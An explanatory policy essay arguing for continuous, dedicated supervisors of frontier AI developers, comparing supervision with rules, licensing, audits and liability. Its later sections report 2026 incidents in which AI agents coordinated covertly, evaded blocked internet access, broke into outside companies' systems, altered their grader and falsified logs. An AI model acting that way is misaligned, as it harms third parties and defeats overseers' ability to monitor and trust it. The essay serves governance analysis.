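# The case for regulators built to supervise autonomous, fast-improving AI

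## The argument in outline

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that build them. Since 2023 a number of researchers, and more recently some legislators, have argued that governments need to supervise these companies through officials who can continuously observe what happens inside them and have discretion to act on what they learn. They argue this because the systems increasingly act on their own, improve quickly (partly because they help build their successors), and could cause some kinds of irreversible harm. Some critics reply that such a supervisor is unnecessary, premature or unworkable, while others think it too weak for the danger.

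Much of the disagreement is about what happens inside the companies, and at what stage, so it helps to know roughly how they work.

### How developers build and use frontier AI

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program made of connected units. Developers shape its behaviour through a training process that sets the strength of each connection, called a "weight", rather than writing the behaviour by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides this process into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular job. In post-training,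 developers prepare the model for use by training it further on chosen material, rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones.

Developers test models as they build them. Some tests measure what a model can do, including dangerous things such as finding security holes in software or helping someone make a biological weapon. In "red teaming", testers look for ways to misuse or break the model. But performance in tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world, a weakness the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evaluation gap". Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

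A company can release a model in two ways. It can let customers use the model over the internet while keeping the weights on servers it controls, so that it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if necessary. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall them.

Staff often use a model themselves well before either kind of release. Internal use is a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, inside the company. Outsiders know very little about it. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that the most serious future risks will probably arise from internal use, because companies will use their most advanced models for AI research before anyone outside has seen them.

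A chatbot answers a question and stops, while an AI agent pursues a task over many steps, using tools, without a person directing each step. Both may use the same underlying model. To make an agent, developers add software that gives the model a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. The model makes a plan, takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action, repeating the process until it finishes or gets stuck. An agent asked to repair a faulty program might read the code, run it, find the error, then write and test a fix, and the person who set the task might look only at the end product. Agents can be more or less autonomous. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a largely Chinese group of experts with some European and other contributors, defines an agent by "relatively little human intervention during execution",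 which allows for some intervention.

Most of the labour in the stages above happens on a computer: writing training code, preparing data, running experiments and reading the results. AI models can do part of each of these tasks. They can also generate artificial data for post-training, and developers can train a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called "distillation". AI research automation is the share of the work of building AI that AI systems do themselves. It differs from recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems improve the process that produces their successors, which then improve it further. Automation can happen without this loop. Distillation, for example, makes good models cheaper, but it needs a better model to copy from, so it cannot directly advance the frontier. The stronger hypothesis of an intelligence explosion is that the loop would compress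 years of AI progress into months or less.

### Where the argument came from

The phrase "frontier AI" entered the policy debate in July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the case for regulating the most capable models as a class. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Many laws and proposals at the time regulated AI according to where people used it, such as in policing or power grids. The paper argued that this approach would miss some of the worst risks from general-purpose models, and gave three reasons.

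Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning and stay hidden after release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024), a shorter restatement of the argument, pointed out that researchers had wide access to OpenAI's GPT-3 for nine months before anyone discovered how much better it performed when told to think step by step. Developers also had no dependable way to stop people from misusing a model once it was in circulation. Capabilities can also spread beyond the people given access to them. Within a week of Meta giving researchers restricted access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users had posted the weights on several websites.

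To deal with this the authors proposed three building blocks:

- Standards: a process, led by experts and open to other interested groups, for writing safety standards and revising them often.
- Visibility: registration, reporting, audits and protection for whistleblowers, so that officials know what companies are building.
- Compliance: some means of making developers follow the standards, which could run from voluntary certification to a supervisory authority with power to impose penalties, or to licensing.

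Licensing here means banning an activity for anyone without prior official permission. Anderljung and colleagues wanted it only for the riskiest activities, and only where other approaches looked inadequate. They thought it might have to cover developing a model as well as releasing it, since thieves can steal an unreleased model and companies already use such models internally. They also acknowledged that regulating too early could lock in poor rules and hinder safety research, and that an agency short of expertise could suffer regulatory capture, a drift towards serving the firms it oversees.

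The 2023 paper's three problems do not include autonomy or self-improvement, although its list of dangerous capabilities does include "evading human control". Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) made both topics more central in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. The paper had 25 authors, including Gillian Hadfield, who had also worked on the 2023 paper. They complained that governance initiatives "barely address autonomous systems". They also set out most of the argument for a tailored supervisor when they wrote that AI, far more than any other safety-critical technology, could act and come up with ideas on its own, "progress explosively", work against its overseers, and do irreversible damage.

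Bengio and colleagues also proposed tougher remedies. They wanted institutions with strong technical expertise and the authority to act swiftly. Developers would carry the burden of proof by making a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within acceptable limits. For exceptionally capable future systems, they wanted governments to be ready to license development, restrict what the systems may do on their own, and halt development or release.

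Both papers are now historical documents. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that, as of December 2026, three serious proposals in the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would let officials make developers set and obey limits on how fast their models gain capability. The leaders of the major developers are calling for a slowdown and for regulation, while Congress and the president are "far from consensus" on the government's role, as Baird wrote in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026).

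### The five premises

No single author states the whole argument in this form, but most versions of it seem to need something like the following.

1. Autonomy: frontier AI systems act without step-by-step human direction.
2. Speed: they improve faster than ordinary regulation can follow.
3. Irreversibility: some of the harm they could do is irreversible, meaning that later correction, compensation or repeal cannot undo it.
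4. The gap: present law and voluntary checks do not meet these features.
5. The remedy: a supervisor designed for these features would do better than the alternatives, at an acceptable cost.

If all five hold, governments should set up such a supervisor.

The autonomy premise matters because much ordinary regulation assumes that the one acting is a person, who can notice a mistake and whom a court can hold responsible. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems had "limited autonomy". Two years later, the state legislators behind the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois were responding to reports that OpenAI's agents had got round safeguards, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide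 AI Safety Pact*). The incident shows that the concern is no longer hypothetical, though it does not establish how often agents behave like this.

The pace of AI progress can be roughly compared with the pace of regulation. Researchers cited in the *International AI Safety Report* estimated that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. According to Hashim and colleagues, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. If the trend held, agents would by then be handling tasks about six times as complex as when the bill passed. This calculation is crude. It relies on benchmark tasks, which tend to overstate what AI systems can do, and on the assumption that a rule written for today's agents would fit tomorrow's badly, which will be true of only some rules.

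The irreversibility premise is only that *some* possible harm is beyond repair. The clearest example is the publication of model weights, because a government cannot recall them afterward. The evidence is much thinner for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear path to regaining it. The *International AI Safety Report* judged in February 2026 that systems at that time lacked the capabilities for such a scenario, though they were improving in relevant areas. Nine months later, the World Internet Conference still described the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks as insufficiently understood.

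Whether there is a gap depends on what one asks the law to do. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which fall far short of a power to stop a model. The companies' voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", according to a September letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and its allies (ARI, 2026). Gaps also exist outside the United States. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

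The first four premises describe a problem. The remedy premise claims that a supervisor is a better response than the alternatives, even after counting its drawbacks. It would be false if a supervisor did no good, or if a simpler licence or a transparency law did as much good with fewer drawbacks. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills defends the premise by arguing that officials facing an uncertain and changing field need room to learn before they commit to fixed rules. He accepts that this discretion can lead to deference to industry or arbitrary decisions, and that a supervisor holding company secrets becomes a target for hackers.

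### Where the objections strike

People who call a supervisor unnecessary dispute premises 1 to 4, which describe the problem. They may argue that agents are still tools under human direction, that progress will be manageable, that the likely harms are recoverable, or that existing law is good enough. The last objection has some merit. Anderljung and Korinek themselves noted that many harmful uses of AI, from criminal impersonation to cyberattacks, are already illegal. And the risks that the World Internet Conference found to be already causing real damage were crime, false information and disruption of critical systems, which governments already have at least some means of dealing with.

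Critics who call supervision premature dispute premise 2, on speed, and premise 5, on the remedy. They argue that there is time to learn more before legislating, and that a supervisor needs tools nobody has built. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation and found that its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that "do not yet exist". Anderljung and colleagues reported much the same shortage in 2023, so three years of waiting have not ended it. That could be a reason to wait longer, or equally a reason to think that the methods will not arrive until some institution has the job of producing them.

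Bengio and colleagues answered the objection directly, claiming that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". They did not estimate either cost. The *International AI Safety Report* is more even-handed, describing an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may be ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave societies exposed.

Another group doubts that officials could do the job at all, which challenges only premise 5. Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, write about financial firms that use AI. A bank's old credit scorecard was a short, fixed list of factors that a supervisor could read. AI models change continuously and behave probabilistically, and even the firm using one cannot fully inspect it. The parallel with frontier developers is imperfect, since a bank typically rents its model while a developer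 has the weights, the training records and the people who built it. But developers do not fully understand their own models either. The risk of regulatory capture is another reason to doubt premise 5. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* defends close supervision against most complaints but concedes that it tends to make capture worse.

The last objection comes from people who accept premises 1 to 4, often in a stronger form, but conclude that supervision is too weak. Like the sceptics, they dispute premise 5, but from the opposite side. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently prohibit systems exceeding human cognitive ability and pause the most advanced development until new safety rules exist. The two camps still overlap, because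 the bill would also leave substantial work for a regulator, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence that would have to approve advanced systems before deployment.

### What a weak premise costs

The first three of the five premises support one another. Agents that can carry out research unsupervised are a large part of the reason to expect faster progress, and fast progress matters more if mistakes are permanent, because a regulator that arrives too late to prevent a reversible harm can still repair it. Doubt about one of these premises therefore weakens the others somewhat, but it rarely defeats the whole case. If nearly all the harm turned out to be repairable, the argument for a power to stop a model before release would be much weaker, but the argument for officials who know what agents are doing inside the companies would still hold.

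The argument is weakened more if premise 4 or 5 is false. If present arrangements already dealt with autonomy, speed and irreversible harm, a new body would have nothing to add. If no supervisor could do better than the alternatives without imposing too great a burden, the first four premises would describe a serious problem, but a new regulator would not be the answer. Even these premises could fail only in part. A supervisor might be good at gathering information but poor at judging when to intervene, which would favour giving it narrower powers.

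Anderljung and Korinek, early proponents of the argument, wrote that governments might need to lighten the burden on developers if AI proved less risky than expected, and that if progress slowed, policy could wait for harms to appear and respond to them. Bengio and colleagues, also early proponents, proposed laws with strict requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. A legislature could adopt such a law without first settling how fast AI will improve, provided that someone can reliably measure when a system has reached those capabilities.

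## What supervision is, and how it differs from rules, licences, audits and lawsuits

The remedy premise concerns a supervisor in particular, a term with a fairly specific meaning that comes from banking. In *Improving the Oversight of Large Financial Institutions*, a speech she gave as chair of the US Federal Reserve, Yellen (2015) distinguished regulation, the rules that firms must follow, from supervision, the monitoring and examination of their day-to-day operations. Wills uses "regulation" more broadly and counts supervision as one kind of it. He says supervision has two elements, information gathering and discretionary authority.

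Supervisors can use their information-gathering powers to see what a company does not publish, without first opening a formal investigation. They can read internal documents, sit in on meetings, interview employees at any level and ask for more data when something puzzles them. At an AI developer, they could learn about unannounced gains in capability and how the company uses its own tools. Bennett's essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* gives a more specific list, which includes logs of model outputs, the reasoning models write out before answering, and "helpful-only" versions that lack the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. Bennett expects supervisors to have little interest in training algorithms, which are also commercially sensitive.

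Discretionary authority means supervisors judge when to intervene and how hard. They might offer informal advice, require a change of practice, delay a product or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They do not always have to find that the company broke a specific rule. US law, for example, lets the Federal Reserve act against "unsafe or unsound" banking practices, a phrase that leaves a lot to the examiner's judgment. The drawback for companies is that they may not know in advance what will satisfy their supervisor.

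The power to obtain information and the discretion to act on it are each of limited use without the other. An official with full access but no power to require changes can only observe. And as Bennett points out, an official who may demand any document already exercises discretion in choosing which ones to demand.

### Continuous attention from dedicated staff

All of this could still be done in one visit a year. Bennett adds that information should flow continuously and particular staff should work on a single firm.

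Supervision can be more or less continuous. Large banks send the Federal Reserve daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. Software can also screen data as it arrives, as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body under public oversight, does with transactions in US securities markets. Such screening only works when the data come in a standard form, so it tends to miss unexpected problems. Supervisors find those through unscheduled inquiries and regular conversations with staff. Supervisors assigned to a single company have time to learn how it works, including its technical systems, its habits and the people who matter, and they do not necessarily need to be based there.

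According to Bennett, in 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned teams of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017), which uses the New York Fed's internal records, reports more variation. Core teams there had 8 to 21 people, 12 on average, and worked alongside about nine risk specialists per firm.

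The head of a supervisory team deals with the bank's chief executive and board, while others meet the finance chief and the heads of business lines. Team members often ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can indicate a problem. They may request any report the bank produces, and they receive so many that they mostly look for changes. Team leaders must normally move on within five years, and had stayed for about 2.3 years on average. Teams had begun moving out of the banks' buildings, partly to protect their independence. Before 2008, as Yellen put it, the Fed looked closely at the trees and not enough at the forest. To correct this, teams devoted about half their work to comparing several firms.

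When a team finds a weakness, it usually writes to the bank's board. Between January 2011 and November 2014, the largest firms under the New York Fed received about 1,340 notices of "matters requiring attention" and 160 of "matters requiring immediate attention". They faced about 20 formal actions, such as orders to stop a practice. The Fed keeps the milder notices confidential, so outsiders see very little of what supervisors do.

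Nuclear supervision is more physical. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. They visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees about safety concerns, sometimes at night or on weekends. They raise problems with the operator and pass serious ones to NRC management, which decides whether to take enforcement action. No inspector may stay at one plant for more than seven years. Specialists from regional offices add perhaps 10 to 25 routine inspections per plant each year, according to a 2012 version of the NRC's *Reactor Inspection Basics*.

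Supervisors in these industries don't try to check everything themselves. In banking, the firm is responsible for finding and managing its own risks, and the supervisor mostly judges whether it does this well. Eisenbach and colleagues describe two exceptions: the Fed assesses a bank's capital and liquidity (roughly, its cushion against losses and its ready cash) itself, and teams sometimes investigate a particular issue in depth, work that took about a quarter of their time in 2014. Bennett would have an AI supervisor work similarly, starting with the developer's own risk management and going further where necessary, for instance by trying to replicate a surprising safety test result.

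People in banking now disagree about how much attention examiners should give to a firm's processes. In November 2025 the Fed told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and avoid "devoting excessive attention to processes", as Sweet (2025) reported for the Associated Press. Industry groups praised the change and the previous head of supervision criticised it. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) has since replaced that guidance with a fuller version. The NRC also plans to drop outdated requirements and make both licensing and oversight more flexible, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). So anyone who wants to copy these regimes for AI has to specify which version they mean.

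### An unplanned improvement over a weekend

Suppose that on a Friday evening a developer leaves an unreleased model working on research tasks. By Sunday night the model has made a large, unplanned improvement to its successor, which now does far better than anyone expected on tests of software engineering and hacking. The developer has no plans to release either model, and nobody has been harmed.

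The case is invented and somewhat compressed. A gain this quick would more plausibly come from post-training or better software around the model than from pre-training. The example is useful because it leaves out the events that most regulation depends on, such as an application, a release or an injury.

With **fixed rules**, a regulator specifies in advance exactly what companies must do, such as which protocol to use when testing for dangerous capabilities. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *From Principles to Rules* that specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but can become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. If the rule requires tests before release, it does not apply on Sunday night, and officials may learn nothing for months. A better rule might require a report within a day whenever an internal model passes a certain score. Officials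 would then know by Monday or Tuesday, if the rule specified the right test. Their power to respond would also depend on whether a rule provided for it.

**Principles.** The same chapter gives "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as an example of a principle. Its main advantage over a rule about releases is that it applies on Sunday night as much as on release day. But the company itself decides what the principle requires that night, and it doesn't have to tell any outsider. Schuett and colleagues therefore recommended starting with principles only if they are combined with close oversight by regulators and third parties, and with an urgent effort to build officials' expertise. On this view, supervision is more a way of enforcing principles than an alternative to them.

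Their recommendation depends on seven assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, and that officials are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They accept that relying more on rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong. The assumption about officials' abilities seems the most important for supervision and the hardest to test before a supervisor exists.

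**Licensing.** *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a possible system in which developers would first notify the government of planned training runs and might eventually need approval for particular runs, as companies do for rocket launches. It treats a frontier training run as expensive, lengthy and carefully planned. The weekend's improvement was unplanned, so nobody applied for permission. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a further licence for developers who build on an approved model, with automatic approval only if they do not significantly increase its capabilities. This fits the weekend case better, but it still relies on developers knowing beforehand what they are about to make.

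A licensing authority could avoid this problem by attaching a condition to the licence, such as a ban on leaving AI research agents unattended. If the company obeyed, the condition would prevent the episode, but it would also prevent a lot of harmless weekend work. Licensing can also be used to bring companies under supervision. Wills's scheme would legally ban certain activities, such as training a frontier model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision.

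**Audits.** A periodic auditor would learn of the weekend's improvement at the next visit and could write a report. Some developers now go further and agree to host embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with staff-like access. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that these arrangements still lack three things that make bank supervision work: pay that the company cannot cut off, a series of escalating responses that everyone knows in advance, and the power to act as the last step. An embedded assessor might learn of the improvement on Monday along with the staff, and could object or, if the agreement allowed it, publish. But the company would still decide whether to carry on. Rosenbacke and colleagues would supply the missing powers by contract at first and by law later, so assessors could eventually become supervisors.

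Liability makes a company pay for harm it has caused. So far there is no harm and nobody to sue, so a court would probably be the last to hear about the weekend, if it heard at all. If the successor did some damage a year later, lawyers might obtain the internal records and reconstruct what happened. The main economic argument for liability is that this prospect may make the company more careful today, but liability gives no official any power on Monday morning.

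**Supervision.** The team assigned to the company could find out on Monday, or on Sunday if it had an automatic feed from the company's monitoring systems. It could read the logs, question the researchers separately and ask the company to test the successor before using it for more research. If the answers were unsatisfactory, it could order a delay, provided the legislature had given it authority over internal use as well as release. None of this would require a rule written in advance for this situation.

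That is close to the best case, and there are reasons to expect worse. Supervisors rely on the company to sort and summarise its data, and the company may not understand what it has. In the OpenAI incident, engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but nobody there grasped its wider significance until an audit in July. A supervisor with the same data would probably not have been much quicker. Bennett's view that training algorithms would rarely matter to supervisors also looks doubtful here, since what the model found may be a better algorithm.

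Bank supervision is also slow to resolve problems. Matters classed as requiring immediate attention that the New York Fed had resolved by November 2014 took a year to close on average, partly because examiners want to know that a fix will last. An AI supervisor would presumably need some way to suspend a risky use before settling the details.

### Whether frontier AI justifies the expense

Because supervision gives officials so much latitude, Wills would reserve it for cases that meet three conditions. The longer paper behind his account, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, lists them: no other approach can achieve the aim, supervision could achieve it, and the aim matters more than the dangers of official discretion.

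Bennett asks what banking and nuclear power have in common that might explain their unusually intensive supervision, and points to complexity, speed, strong incentives to game the rules, high stakes and a small number of firms. Bennett acknowledges a weakness in this method, which is that an industry may have acquired its supervisors for political reasons rather than good ones. Public alarm after accidents could be one such reason, although the NRC launched its resident inspectors in 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island.

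Frontier AI easily meets the condition of complexity, but it is complex in a somewhat different way from banks. Much of a bank's complexity lies in its organisation, which an examiner can learn about from documents and interviews. AI developers do not fully understand their own models, so a supervisor's dedicated staff would learn a good deal about an AI company but less about its models.

Fast-improving AI also meets the condition of speed. Continuous supervision makes most sense where problems don't arise on a schedule, and Bennett notes that developers' safety tests currently cluster around releases, so they would miss the weekend entirely. But a system can also change too fast for its supervisors. People who meet the company every Monday may be able to oversee a system that changes monthly, but probably not one that changes hourly.

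Bennett is unsure what makes an industry prone to gaming, but points mainly to the money at stake. In the OpenAI incident, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, agents under evaluation altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. Bank examiners do not face this problem. A supervisor's right to demand any record is a good defence against a company that selects what to show, but does not help if the records are false. The supervisor would need logs that the agents could not alter.

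Bennett assumes that the stakes in AI are at least comparable with those in finance and nuclear power. Wills is more cautious and describes many of the most serious risks as speculative, which he treats as another reason to let officials learn before they settle the rules. This argument seems right for a small team with good access, but it is less convincing for a large agency with power to delay products. The case for such an agency depends more on how likely the serious harms are and whether anyone could repair them.

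The small number of firms is probably the condition that most favours supervision at present. Bennett counts three to six American companies at the frontier, compared with 54 nuclear plants. Placing twenty officials at each of six companies would take 120 people, fewer than the NRC's 150 or so resident inspectors. Salaries would add to the cost, since these officials could earn far more in the industry, and supervision would also take up the companies' time and could cause delays. But the number of firms may not stay small, because AI capabilities have tended to become cheaper to reproduce. A national supervisor also has no natural way to gain access to a foreign developer, and once a company publishes a model's weights, Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, there is no company for a supervisor to sit inside.

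### The lack of agreed measures

Banks and reactors have another advantage that these five conditions leave out. People broadly agree on how to measure their risks, whereas nobody has an equivalent for the safety of a frontier model. Bankers use "value at risk", an estimate of the loss that a set of investments should only rarely exceed over a given period. Nuclear engineers estimate "core damage frequency", the expected rate of accidents that damage a reactor's core. The NRC also compares each plant's performance with set thresholds and publishes the results in colours from green to red.

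*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes early-warning reports and safety buffers for risks that build up inside several AI developers at once. These would be modelled on the financial reforms after 2008, but "with explicit translation". That translation is likely to be difficult, because a bank's buffer is an amount of money and it isn't obvious what the corresponding quantity would be for an AI developer.

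Bennett replies that the lack of measures, if anything, strengthens the case for supervision over fixed rules. It's hard to write a good rule about a quantity nobody can measure, but a supervisor can weigh several kinds of imperfect evidence and change its approach as the science improves. Schuett and colleagues similarly think principles suit cases where the regulator does not know exactly which behaviour would serve its aim.

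This is a good argument against writing detailed rules now, but a weaker argument that a supervisor would succeed. Without an agreed measure, officials can judge whether a developer's procedures look sensible more easily than whether they work. A company ordered to stop has more room to contest the order, and outsiders will struggle to tell a sensibly restrained supervisor from a captured one. The Fed can tell its examiners to spend less time on processes because they can still examine capital and liquidity. An AI supervisor given the same instruction would have much less left to examine.

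So part of a supervisor's job would be to help develop the missing measures, using access that outside researchers lack. Schuett and colleagues expect frontier AI regulation to become more rule-based over time. How quickly that happens would depend heavily on whether officials and developers could agree on what to measure.

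## Autonomy: overseeing systems that act without step-by-step direction

AI agents are autonomous by definition, in the weak sense that they work without step-by-step direction. This supports creating a new kind of regulator only if agents have so much autonomy, and of such a sort, that governments' usual ways of checking on companies would no longer work.

### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is a matter of degree. It depends on how long a system works before a person looks at the result, what it can access in the meantime, and who can interrupt it. The same model can therefore have more autonomy in one use than in another. A developer might use a model to suggest single lines of code, which a programmer accepts or deletes. It might also leave that model to repair a program overnight inside a sealed copy of the company's software, or to run experiments all weekend with access to the company's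 computing cluster.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) uses "fully autonomous" only for systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, and "semi-autonomous" for systems over which people keep some control. However, a company may not know which kind of system it has. In the incidents described below, both developers wrongly believed that their agents had no open access to the internet.

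The power to interrupt a system is partly technical and partly organisational. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish between whether anyone can stop a system and whether an identifiable person has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. A company may have a working off switch but nobody who knows that they should use it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) likewise lists interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles for managing agents.

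Autonomy is different from capability. A crude program that trades shares with nobody watching has far more autonomy than a very capable model that only answers questions. The two tend to rise together because people leave better systems alone for longer, but a regulator that looked only at the model would miss how the company had set it up. After its agents broke into another company's systems during a test, OpenAI measured how often its models would compromise computer infrastructure in the same kind of test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT customers get.

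Autonomy is also different from having goals of one's own. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish "goal autonomy", which only the human user has, from "solution autonomy", the freedom to choose the means, which the user gives to the agent. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, calls this freedom "delegated discretion". Whether training can also give agents goals that nobody assigned is more contested, but the autonomy premise does not depend on the answer, because an agent that pursues only its assigned goal can still do harm through the means it chooses.

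### Why agents strain ordinary regulation

Regulators usually inspect a product before a company sells it, an output after it appears, or a decision a person made, but each of these approaches works less well for AI agents.

Inspecting a product works best when the product has one job. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, provides for what Reed and colleagues describe as effectively a driving test for self-driving cars. A general-purpose agent might do both bookkeeping and security research, so no test can cover more than a small part of what it will do. Inspecting outputs can miss problems, because an agent can return a correct answer after doing something unacceptable to get it. There may also be no human decision to inspect, because the harm came from a long series of small acts that nobody chose as a whole, each a response to the one before.

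Reed and colleagues make a more general version of this argument. Regulation requires a company to identify risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failures and correct them, on the assumption that the company can foresee and control the risks of its activity. Agents make the first two tasks harder because their actions are difficult to predict. They make the last two harder because their behaviour is difficult to reproduce, and because an agent's explanation of what it did may be unrelated to the real cause. A supervisor who studies one breach in detail may therefore learn little about whether the same agent would repeat it.

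Reed and colleagues argue that an agent is less predictable than an employee, because it does not reach decisions the way a person does and may tolerate quite different risks from the firm that uses it. They are responding to the objection that employees are unpredictable too, and that employers have always had to answer for them.

They conclude that supervision after the event "becomes ineffective as a risk management tool", and that regulation has to become active instead. Either the company or the regulator needs to watch what an agent does while it runs. The company also needs to technically limit what the agent can do, since a policy of reviewing its decisions later is not enough. They don't think this fully solves the problem, because training may reward agents for evading the monitors.

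The word "ineffective" seems a little strong, because the 2026 incidents show that reviewing old records can reveal a great deal, though too late to help anyone the agents have already harmed. The paper, which Microsoft helped to fund, is mainly about firms that use AI in areas such as finance and online content. These firms often buy a system from a supplier that bought it from another supplier, and none of them has a full view of it. A frontier developer running its own model has far more knowledge and control, so some of the paper's argument applies less strongly to it.

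The paper also identifies an incentive problem that does apply to frontier developers. Rules that punish a company only for dangers it knew about can discourage it from monitoring closely, because monitoring produces evidence of what it knew, and a company that monitors little can plead ignorance. A supervisor with its own right to see the company's records would reduce the benefit of not looking, provided the company kept records at all.

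### The incidents of 2026

The OpenAI incident began on 12 May 2026, during a training run, when an agent that should have been working alone left a note in a shared internal system asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and replied, and over the following weeks agents came to use the system as a message board. Two weeks after the first note, an agent also got access to the internet, which OpenAI had meant to block.

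An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the people who later dealt with the consequences did not know how much it mattered. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the shared system and it went down. OpenAI's security staff treated the outage as a security fault. They closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the system, which incidentally wiped the message board, then restarted the company's cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Between 10 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face, which publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it made the connection the next day, nearly eight weeks after its staff first saw the warning signs.

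An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible for the intrusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the intrusion the most severe activity of this kind that the company has found from its models.

It is hard to identify a moment when any person or agent decided on a break-in. People at OpenAI chose the test problems, the training and the weaker safeguards, but not what the agents then did. The agents had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and nearly all the problems discussed on the message board during the intrusion came from those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere, shared what they found, and began to divide up the work. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. It continued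 after another agent posted "GO". Some other agents declined to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

In response to OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, in which models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The cause was more mundane than at OpenAI. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm meant the models did have access. The models had been told to break into a target, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise. In one incident, code that a model had put online ran on 15 real machines, one of which belonged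 to a security company the model had never targeted.

The three models responded differently to signs that a target was real. The oldest noted the signs in its reasoning in all four of its runs and continued each time. Another correctly suspected that it was on the real internet but then concluded that it was not, partly because the systems it found gave the year as 2026. The newest model stopped. Anthropic sees this as consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison.

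Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate is weak evidence about ordinary use because the runs tested hacking ability without the usual safeguards. The count is also incomplete. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found that its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which included a fourth incident, from January.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. This is some evidence against assuming that public officials would run such tests more safely than companies do.

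### Late detection and loss of control

These cases are strong evidence that companies can be slow to notice what their agents are doing. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to understand what its staff had seen, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. Two of the first three organisations that Anthropic's models had entered noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. In each case the developer had records showing what had happened, but either nobody looked at them in time or the person who looked did not see why they mattered.

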